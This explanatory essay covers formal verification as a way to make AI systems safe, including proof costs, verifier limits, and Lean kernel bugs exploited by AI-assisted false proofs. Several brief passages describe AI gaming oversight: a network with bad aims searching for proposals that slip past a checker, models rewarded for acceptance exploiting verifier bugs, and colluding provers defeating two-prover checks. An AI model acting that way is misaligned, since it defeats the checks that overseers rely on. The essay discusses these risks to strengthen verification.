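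This argument is sound, but it only rules out proving that x is complex. Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove compliance. Suppose the policy is that a robot's speed must not exceed one metre per second, the input is a million random bits from a camera, and the output is a speed of 0.5. A verifier can certify this case by comparing 0.5 with 1, even though the string is as complex as a string of its length can be. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output. That is good advice, but it wouldn't help if the conclusion were right, because some compliant cases would then have no proof of compliance in the verifier's own system.

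Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. A system counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

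In its simplest form, the proof uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will finish. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI can't answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. A human who assumes that the AI is safe can prove this, but the AI can't give the correct answer.

The problem is real but very narrow. The AI fails on a program written specifically to contradict it, and a second AI that the program doesn't call could answer correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through networks, and they note that safety, trust and AGI might still be compatible under looser definitions. Their theorem allows a system to be safe, trusted and extremely useful, as long as it declines some questions.

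### The price of leaving the network unverified

The general reply to these arguments is also to let the verifier decline to certify a system. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it certifies every true one. Safety needs only soundness. Rice's theorem and the result of Panigrahy and Sharan rule out a verifier that is both sound and complete, while the hardness theorems imply that a complete one will sometimes be very slow. As in model checking, a sound verifier with a time limit avoids both problems by declining to certify some safe systems.

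The competition gives some idea of how many. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, calculates bounds but never splits a problem into cases, and it answers "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a set of malware detectors, it proved 120 and the winner proved 121. On one set of image classifiers, it proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127, but the α,β-CROWN team had assembled that set and left out the cases that simple bounds could settle. So a simple verifier may reject very little or nearly everything, depending on the networks.

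Rejecting a proposal is harmless only if doing nothing is safe. The warehouse robot can wait in the corridor when a proof fails, but an aircraft on a collision course needs another controller ready to take over, preferably one simple enough to verify in advance.

Most proposals for guaranteed safety avoid verifying large networks by verifying their outputs instead, so none of the theorems about arbitrary networks applies directly. Accepting only outputs written in a restricted form can make verification easier still. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and proposes physically enforced limits that hold whatever state the software is in. A mechanical speed limiter on a robot would be an example.

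This approach gives up any guarantee about the network's aims or what it will propose next. If those aims are bad, the network may search for harmful proposals that pass the check by exploiting something the specification or world model leaves out. Yao's point about capable systems seeking out rare failures applies here. A mistake in the world model that a human engineer would never run into becomes dangerous when a strong optimiser is looking for it. The effort saved on verifying the network may have to go into a better specification and a more accurate model.

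Checking outputs is also of little use for systems that give advice or hold conversations. The verifier would need a model of how people will react to what they read, and nobody has one that would support a proof.

This approach also does not always remove neural networks from the proof. The warehouse model assumes that the sensors correctly report which aisles are empty. If the sensor is a camera, a neural network probably decides whether there is a person in the picture, and the proof about the gates no longer applies if that network misses someone. Verifying the network would require a mathematical definition of every image that contains a person. Today's tools can prove only that a correct answer stays the same under small changes to particular images. An engineer could avoid this problem by replacing the camera with a simpler sensor, such as a light beam across the entrance that counts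 people in and out. If a task requires recognising things, the network's reliability remains an assumption supported by testing instead of proof.

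## What hand-written proofs of software have cost

Ordinary software is easier to reason about than a neural network, because a programmer wrote each line for a purpose. Before AI systems could write proofs, specialists wrote them by hand for a few substantial programs. Their records give the pessimistic view some support. They show how much work verification has taken in practice, whereas the complexity theorems describe the worst case.

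### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. By 2009 a team in Sydney had proved in Isabelle that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Donaldson gives the size of the kernel as 8,700 lines of C and the size of the whole proof development as about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, against 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out at 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

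Much of that effort went into the more than 150 invariants the team needed, such as the rule that a reference in use always points to an object of the expected type. Every kernel operation has to preserve all of them, even those that seem unrelated to it.

The 20 person-years of verification cost less than conventional high-assurance certification but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, according to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later review by Klein, Andronick and colleagues on the seL4 team. The comparison with certification relies on rules of thumb that differ widely. In 2009 the team used $10,000 per line of code, which would be $87 million for seL4. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021), a set of lecture slides by one of the kernel's developers, gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Even at the lower figure, seL4 was cheaper if a person-year cost less than about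 $390,000.

CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, had a lower ratio of proof to code, with a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler. According to Donaldson, about 6,000 of its 42,000 lines are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the programming languages involved, and 32,000 are the correctness proof.

CompCert is about two-thirds the size of seL4 but needed only about a quarter as much proof per line. Structure probably explains more of the difference than length does. A compiler translates a program in stages, and each stage can have its own proof, whereas a kernel's operations all act on the same memory.

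The seL4 proofs later grew to more than 600,000 lines, while the kernel grew only to about 10,000. The team was proving more about the kernel, for example that one program can't read another's data without permission. It was also adding features and supporting new hardware, so the growth doesn't mean that each line of code became three times harder to verify.

### Proof size and the square of statement size

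Two programs are too few to show how cost grows. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) therefore compares 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems used to build large proofs. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proofs and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

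They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions it uses, directly or indirectly. If a lemma mentions only the term "valid state", and that term depends on 40 other definitions, the statement has size 41. They measured the size of a proof by counting the lines needed to state and prove the lemma and every other lemma in the project that it relies on.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, found that proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. A quadratic curve fitted the data better than a straight line or an exponential curve, but the fit varied by project. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve no better than the average, ranged from 0.154 to 0.845. The lowest value came from the proof of confidentiality, where many lemmas mentioned seL4's entire specification without using its contents. When Matichuk stopped counting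 definitions that a proof never used, the range improved to between 0.694 and 0.937. Nobody can calculate this adjusted size until the proof exists, so it can't be used directly to forecast costs.

Under a square law, a statement three times as large needs about nine times as much proof. The fitted curves also contain smaller terms that change this ratio somewhat. For the lemmas about seL4's invariants, Matichuk's curve gives about 2,700 lines of proof for a statement with 300 definitions and 31,000 for one with 900, which is more than eleven times as much.

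Matichuk's explanation is that verifying n properties over k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. If a kernel has ten operations and ten invariants, somebody has to show that each operation preserves each invariant, which takes 100 small proofs. With thirty of each, it takes 900. But if the kernel grows to thirty operations and still needs only ten invariants, it takes 300, which is still ten proofs per operation. The square law therefore depends on the number of properties growing along with the code. That number can grow even if the safety specification stays fixed, because new components may need new invariants, as the second warehouse robot did.

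Matichuk concludes that proofs may grow much faster than code as systems get larger. seL4's 10,000 lines of code had over 500,000 lines of proof by 2018. Under a square law, a program ten times as long might need a hundred times as much proof, or about 50 million lines. At the original project's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, that would take 5,000 person-years. Square-law growth is still much slower than the exponential growth of state explosion, since doubling the size of a statement only multiplies the length of its proof by four.

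One reason to distrust the extrapolation is that the study compared lemmas within finished projects, not whole systems of different sizes. Estimating the cost of a system requires combining it with two other studies of seL4, which found that code length grows in proportion to specification length and effort in proportion to proof length. Klein and colleagues warn that the three studies didn't measure quite the same things. The lemmas also overlap, because the total for a large one includes all the smaller ones it depends on, so 15,018 lemmas provide less evidence than 15,018 independent proofs would.

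The pattern is also far from universal. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, repeated the analysis on all 215 entries then in the archive. The square law fitted well, with an R² above 0.7, in only 50 of them. In about half, it fitted poorly or there were too few lemmas to tell. The best fits were mostly in software verification, but even among these the multiplier on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so an engineer could not use one project's curve to estimate the proof effort for another. For a statement with 100 definitions, the squared term comes to 700 lines at one extreme and about 213,000 at the other.

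### Changing a program after proving it

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would never work for real software, largely because real software keeps changing. In a passage that Donaldson quotes, they allowed that a fanatic might spend years verifying an important program if it were sure to stay the same, but they saw "no reason to believe" that a modified program would be any easier to verify than the original. They doubted that a proof would carry over after even a one-line change, because such a change can alter a program's behaviour unpredictably. They also doubted that proofs of small parts would add up to a proof of a large system.

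"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also argues that proofs of software can't earn trust the way mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, use it and correct it, and nobody would do that for thousands of tedious lines about a billing system. Proof assistants have largely answered this objection because a machine can check every line, although people still have to read the specification.

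The paper remains controversial. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that a collection of classic computer science papers included it even though a colleague of the editor accused it of overreach. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to it in 1979 with a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that it made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering that ignored verification with a kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification believed in.

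The seL4 team's experience supports part of the objection about change. One new feature, reply capabilities, gave programs single-use permissions to answer a message. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The existing proofs relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting permissions, and the new feature did both in many more places. Some of those conditions did not hold there, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

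Other changes took much less work. When the team optimised a few lines without altering what the kernel did, the effort to re-verify it was roughly proportional to the size of the edit. A new system call that ran a short sequence of existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A much larger change, which added interrupts and memory management, modified 12% of the kernel's prototype code and added another 37%. Re-verification then took up to two person-years, about 32% of the effort spent until then.

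So reply capabilities took more than three times as much of the effort as their share of the code, while the much larger change took less than its share. The effort depended on how many existing invariants a change disturbed. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that a small edit can require a great deal of work, but the team never had to start again from scratch. It also no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, which is one of the most common reasons for changing ordinary software.

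### Automated proofs that break for no logical reason

Isabelle users write out much of a proof themselves. Dafny, a programming language that Amazon uses heavily and helps develop, leaves more of the proof to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of logical formulas. The programmer writes the code, its specification and some hints, and the solver tries to fill in the rest. This saves a lot of work, but a proof that used to succeed can fail after an unrelated edit, a problem engineers call brittleness or instability.

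Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives the example of a function that adds two fractions. The solver verifies it in one version of Dafny. Verification fails if the programmer adds a line that stores the sum in an unused variable, even though the function still returns the same answer. The original function also fails verification in the next major version of Dafny.

This happens because the solver starts from the given facts and applies one rule after another until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. At each step many rules may apply, and the solver has no reliable way to tell which will help, so some choices are arbitrary. Renaming a variable or adding a definition can change those choices and send the search in an unproductive direction. The program is still correct when this happens, so brittleness wastes engineers' time but doesn't let unsafe code through.

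*Proof, but at What Cost?*, the abstract of a talk, reports that the core Dafny team at Amazon considered brittleness by far the biggest threat to the language's adoption. Donaldson notes that brittleness in one project, the engine that authorises requests to Amazon's cloud services, grew with the amount of code until it delayed deployments.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years building a verified authorization engine because the old one had become so hard to change safely. The new engine handles a billion requests per second. Specification, proofs and implementation took about a third of the effort. The rest went into a compiler that produces readable Java and into testing, including a comparison with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real requests. The engineers report that they have changed the engine quickly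 since its launch in 2024, because they can prove that each change does only what they intend.

Good structure makes proofs less brittle. In the fractions example, an improved version still failed two of five trials in which Dafny randomly renamed variables and reordered definitions. The programmer then moved three steps into separate lemmas, so that the solver received only the facts relevant to each, and the function passed all five. In another example, stating which of two facts applied in each case cut the solver's work by about 90%.

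Researchers have also tried to reduce brittleness by improving the tools. McLaughlin (2024), in *Enhancing Proof Stability*, predicted that a more economical way of using Dafny would remove brittleness from Amazon's projects entirely. *Helping users to reduce Brittleness in their Dafny programs* (2025) reports that new language features significantly reduced brittleness in code used at large scale. Zhou, Shah and colleagues, in *Cazamariposas*, instead diagnose and repair broken proofs automatically. Dafny's developers expect brittleness to remain possible in any language that combines expressive specifications with this much automation, but they think good practice can make it rare.

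### Reuse, design and experience

About 9 of the 20 person-years spent on seL4 went into one-time groundwork, such as proof tools and libraries, that later projects could use. The team estimated that a similar verification of a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel, which is only twice the estimated effort of building such a kernel without proofs. This was a forecast by people with an interest in the method.

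Later theorems about seL4 provide firmer evidence, since they could build on the original proof. Klein and colleagues found security properties much easier to prove about the abstract specification than about the C code, and the original proof guarantees that the results also hold for the code. According to Matichuk's figures, the proof that programs can't change data without permission added about 8,100 lines, while a single step of the original proof, from the abstract specification to a more detailed one, has about 68,000.

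Reuse between projects has been less common. Blanchette and colleagues found that 106 of the archive's 215 entries had no connection to any other, and that only nine others imported the most popular entry. Isabelle's own libraries were reused more, probably because the developers wrote them for general use and concentrated on basic topics. About twenty entries used the most popular library.

Engineers can also design a system so that it is easier to verify. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how they did this for seL4. During the first stage of the proof, the team made about 500 changes to its two specifications, roughly half of them to make verification easier. Amazon went further and rewrote its whole engine in Dafny, because the old Java code relied on features that verification tools handled badly.

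Verification did not make either system slow. seL4 took 224 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, although the team had not yet verified seL4's fast route for passing messages when it published the figure. Amazon's new engine was three times as fast as the old one.

Amazon also needed less proof per line of code. Chakarov and colleagues give a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for the first version of seL4. Experience can't account for the whole difference, because an authorisation engine is a simpler kind of program than a kernel, and Dafny's solver handles proof steps that Isabelle users had to write out. A cleaner comparison comes from Matichuk, who developed a language for automating repetitive proof steps and used it to shorten several existing seL4 proofs substantially. Such savings reduce the cost of each line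 of proof but don't necessarily change how fast the number of lines grows. If that number rises with the square of a system's size, making proofs ten times cheaper lets the same budget cover a system only about three times as large.

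## The argument that capable AI can supply the proofs

Most of the effort behind seL4 and CompCert went into finding proofs, while checking them took only computer time. If the AI that proposes a program must also prove it safe, whoever wants to use the program only has to check the proof. On this view, a more capable AI can propose more complicated programs, but it can also find the harder proofs they need.

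### Code that carries its own proof

Computer scientists worked out this division of labour in the 1990s, when the untrusted party was another programmer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that an operating system could safely run a stranger's program if it came with a formal proof of its safety. They called such a program proof-carrying code, and Necula explained the method in detail in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

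The code consumer, who will run the program, first publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. It also states what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it finishes.

The code producer writes the program and gives an invariant for every loop. A simple algorithm goes through the program once and produces a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program. The consumer's computer recomputes the formula from the program it received and checks that the proof is valid for that formula. After that, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

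One of Necula's examples is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list. In memory, a list is a chain of cells, each of which leads to an item and to the next cell, and a zero marks the end. The routine could be unsafe if it treated an arbitrary number as an address and read memory it isn't allowed to access. The loop's invariant is that one register (a storage slot in the processor) holds a list and another holds an integer. On each pass, the routine stops if the first register is zero. Otherwise the register must hold the address of a cell, so reading the cell is safe. The rest of the chain is also a list, so the invariant still holds on the next pass.

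If somebody alters the program or the proof on its way to the consumer, the check will usually fail. If the check passes, the altered program still obeys the policy and is safe to run. The consumer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program. The trusted base consists of the policy, the algorithm that produces the formula and the proof checker, and it is no larger when an AI replaces the human producer.

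### A proof that is hard to find and quick to check

The fifteen puzzle shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. Fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four frame with one empty square, and any tile next to the empty square can slide into it. The tiles start in order, with the empty square at the bottom right. The specification is that no sequence of moves swaps tiles 14 and 15 and leaves everything else in its starting place. Many people tried to reach that arrangement during a craze for the puzzle in 1880.

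A model checker that visited every reachable arrangement of the 15-puzzle would have to check about 10 trillion, but a proof needs only one number. That number is the count of tile pairs in which the larger tile comes first, reading row by row and skipping the gap, plus the number of the row that contains the gap. The invariant is that this total is always even.

At the start, no pair is out of order and the gap is in row 4, so the total is 4. Sliding a tile sideways changes neither the reading order nor the gap's row. Sliding a tile up or down moves it past three others in the reading order. This reverses the order of three pairs, so the number of out-of-order pairs changes by an odd number. The gap's row also changes by one, so the total changes by an even number and stays even. Swapping 14 and 15 would put one pair out of order with the gap in row 4, so the arrangement is unreachable because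 its total is 5, which is odd.

A ten-by-ten version of the puzzle has about 5 × 10¹⁵⁷ reachable arrangements. The same proof works, except that a tile moving up or down passes nine others instead of three, and the gap starts in row 10.

People who would never have thought of adding those two numbers can follow the proof in a few minutes. A proof checker needs even less ability, because it only compares each step with a fixed list of permitted rules. It does the same thing whether the proof came from a student or from an AI that knows more mathematics than any person. If the AI is mistaken or dishonest, some step will break a rule. If the AI fails a thousand times before it succeeds, the verifier spends time on a thousand failed checks, but nothing unsafe runs.

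### Why some researchers expect verification to become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro draw the most ambitious conclusion from this. They call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because people can check a proof without knowing whether the system that wrote it shares their goals. They want drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips to operate only with a proof of safety. People would control the specifications, with help from AI, and AI would write the code and the proofs, often together.

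In 2023 they conceded that AI did not yet have all the abilities this required, but they relied on the trend. One system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests they were right about the trend.

In December 2025 Kleppmann wrote that for most software the expected cost of bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. He thinks this is partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. Suppose that verifying a 10,000-line program takes half a person-day per line, as it did for seL4, and that a person-day costs $1,000. The proof then costs $5 million. If bugs would cost the developer $1 million and users another $7 million, verification is worthwhile for society but not for the developer. If AI makes the proof ten times cheaper, at $500,000, it is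 worthwhile for the developer too.

Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs much cheaper and more useful, since a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. He thinks language models' tendency to invent things hardly matters when they write proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expects the hard part to become writing the right specification, and thinks that culture may soon hold verification back more than technology does.

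His comparison explains why cheaper proofs would lead people to verify many more of today's programs. It doesn't establish that verification will remain worthwhile as programs grow, because that also depends on how quickly their proofs get longer.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), an interview with Lorica, that although Lean is a large piece of software, anyone relying on a Lean proof needs to trust only the kernel, the part that checks proofs. Users can also export a proof and check it with other programs. In *Lean*, a talk given in March 2026, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input.

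### When no short proof exists

A better prover can find a short proof faster, but only if one exists. Whether a short proof must exist depends on the kind of claim.

The claim that a controller can fail often has a simple certificate, a sequence of events that anyone can replay to see the failure. The claim that some delivery schedule meets every deadline also has one, the schedule itself. Every true claim in the class NP has a short certificate that is quick to check, so AI helps immediately by searching for it. But safety is usually a claim that something holds in every case. If each case is quick to describe and check, the claim belongs to the class coNP. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some true claims in coNP have no short proof that is quick to check.

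This difficulty already arises for SAT solvers. When no values make a formula true, a solver can prove this by resolution, which combines two conditions at a time. For example, it derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x, or z", because x is either true or false. If the solver derives a contradiction, the formula has no solution. A resolution proof can be exponentially longer than the formula (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*).

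A classic example is the claim that eleven robots can't each have one of ten aisles to itself. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proofs of such claims grows exponentially with the number of aisles. A person would observe that eleven is more than ten, and proof systems that can express counting have short proofs of these claims. So a capable AI can sometimes avoid a very long proof by finding a better concept, as with the total in the fifteen puzzle.

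If NP and coNP differ, however, every proof system leaves some true claims without short proofs. Nobody knows how often safety claims about useful systems are among them. The warehouse robot's invariant was short because it recorded the reason for the design, and a design that an AI arrived at by trial and error may lack such a reason.

### Questioning the prover instead of reading the proof

A verifier can sometimes avoid reading a long proof by asking the prover questions. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give an example with two graphs, each a set of labelled points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that the graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. To test this without working it out for itself, the verifier secretly picks one graph at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from.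 If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

In an interactive proof, the verifier must run in polynomial time, and a false claim must have only a tiny chance of passing. Adi Shamir completed the proof that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). These include CTL and LTL model checking for systems described by their components. In principle, a weak computer can therefore check an answer that it could not calculate itself.

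The main trick is to turn logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. This expression gives the right answer for 0 and 1, but it also has a value for other numbers, such as −23 when x = 5 and y = 7. Suppose a prover lies about one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings of 100 variables. A verifier that tried true-or-false settings at random would almost certainly miss the lie. But two different expressions of this kind disagree at nearly every point once the variables can take values from a large enough set of numbers. The verifier therefore asks the prover about random points and checks whether the answers are consistent.

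Czerner, Esparza and Winslow built a model checker, iSMC, that certifies its answers this way. In experiments that gave the prover up to 15 minutes, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and its chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. The prover took up to 2.8 times as long to answer the verifier's queries as to solve the problem. Certification also required a slower solver, which took on average nearly six times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker.

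The prover still has to calculate the answer. The solver in iSMC uses binary decision diagrams, so it can suffer from state explosion like other symbolic model checkers. The theorem that IP = PSPACE allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI has. An interactive proof can make the verifier's work very small, but no prover can answer the verifier's questions if the calculation they depend on would take 40 trillion years.

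A verifier can check even more if it questions two provers separately and compares their answers. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a proof that a verifier with two provers can check any computation of T steps in time that depends only on the length of the input and a power of log T. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, log T is just 100.

Czerner and colleagues tested ResCertify, a two-prover protocol for resolution proofs, on formulas with up to 250 variables. The verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker that reads the whole proof, but the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary SAT solver. They caution that a verifier can't confirm that the two provers are separate, so the method guards against mistakes but not against deliberate attacks. The provers can be two copies of the same AI, because the theory allows them to agree on a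 strategy beforehand. But each copy must not find out what the verifier asked the other, and that could be hard to guarantee with an AI that is good at finding security flaws.

### Models that prove their own answers

Developers can also train AI systems to produce proofs that a particular verifier will accept. Users can't tell from a model's average benchmark score whether its answer to a particular question is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People design the verifier and prove that it will very rarely accept a wrong answer from any model, even one built with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

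Training affects only how often the model convinces the verifier. If the model does so on 90% of questions, and the verifier has at most a 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer, at least 89% of the model's answers are correct. The user also knows to reject the answers that the verifier did not accept.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For example, to prove that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a model could supply the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462 and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 21.

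Amit and colleagues describe two methods for training a model to convince a verifier. In one, the model learns from records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In the other, the model tries to convince the verifier and receives a reward when it succeeds. They report that developers have since widely adopted a version of the reward method for large language models. This supports the view that capable AI can supply the proofs, because a verifier can judge any number of attempts without a human teacher.

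The method requires a verifier that somebody can define and prove sound, which is possible for arithmetic and formal proofs but not for most advice. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores learned verifiers. These could cover questions that nobody can define formally, but a learned verifier doesn't normally come with a proof that it rejects every wrong answer. Even when the verifier's design is sound, if the program that implements it has a bug, rewarding a model for acceptance encourages the model to exploit that bug.

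### When the proof checker is wrong

Kleppmann described the proof checker as a small, verified piece of code that would be virtually impossible to fool. Lean's official kernel was not verified, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with help from AI, which exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel sometimes discarded part of a definition without checking it, and an error hidden there could be used to prove any statement.

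*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour. Less than a week earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug. Patrick Hulin had found that bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for July 2026.

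Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anybody reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) questioned the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who originally developed Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing huge proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't work either. He preferred a smaller kernel. HOL Light, for example, derives features such as recursive data types from a few basic rules. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in code outside the kernel can't make the system accept a false theorem.

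Independent checkers did better in later tests. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used AI to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted, though Lean's developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. A second checker therefore helps, but less than it would if the two checkers' errors were unrelated. In that case, two checkers that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof would both accept it one time in a million. In practice, programmers can make the same mistake in both programs, and an AI can search for a proof that exploits a different bug in each.

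So far the danger seems to come from people who ask AI to look for such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions.

AI also helped build a better checker. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a Lean checker with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The guarantee is incomplete because it assumes that set theory is consistent and that the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof correctly. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the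 programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method.

By November there were dozens of Lean checkers. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that month, people used con-leche to check it.

The length of AI-written proofs now puts more strain on checkers. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, while a proof of one result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million. That is about four times as many as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. At the speed it checks Mathlib, con-leche would take about 11 hours to check a billion lines, which would be acceptable for many purposes. But de Moura warns that the current way of exporting and rechecking proofs does not scale to libraries of this size. Lean's developers are working on binary export formats and on independent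 checkers that can process a proof incrementally.

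## What AI-written proofs have cost so far

AI-written proofs about software also run to millions of lines. They have taken far less human labour per line than seL4's proof, so a proof's length no longer indicates how much work people put into it.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI or verification services. Anyone with enough computing power can recheck a published proof, but rechecking can't confirm a company's estimate of how long people would have taken to write the proof, or show whether the company picked programs that were easy to verify.

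### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a verification company, started their proofs about 123 open-source libraries from existing fuzz tests. In fuzzing, a program feeds a library enormous numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. A programmer first writes an entry point, a short piece of code that passes each input to the library. The 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects.

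A fuzz test already contains the simple specification that no input should crash the program. The corresponding theorem is that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs. Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, which are checks that programmers put in their own code.

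Software converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to write 239 specifications by hand. The proofs rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, but the same model can be reused for every program.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq. That is 72 times the length of Mathlib. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

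The ratio of proof to code looks much higher for small programs. cJSON, a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, needed about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, but most of the proof covers runtime code that cJSON shares with other programs. If the shared part were nine-tenths of the total, cJSON's own code would account for about 160 lines of proof per line. The shared part doesn't have to grow with the program, so cJSON's ratio is a poor guide to how much proof a library ten times as large would need.

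Part of the work of verifying existing software is discovering that the theorem is false. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. No proof was possible until somebody had fixed such bugs. A human verifier can lose a lot of time trying to prove a false theorem. In *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026), a software engineer describes working for many hours on a proof before realising that the statement was false.

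The no-crash property is weak. A version of cJSON that rejected every file would satisfy it, because the program would always finish normally. The guarantee also applies only to the parts of a library that the entry point can reach. The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or laptops use. The same C code compiled for another processor becomes different instructions and would need its own proof.

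For one program, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the zlib format. This is a stronger property than not crashing because it requires the output to be right.

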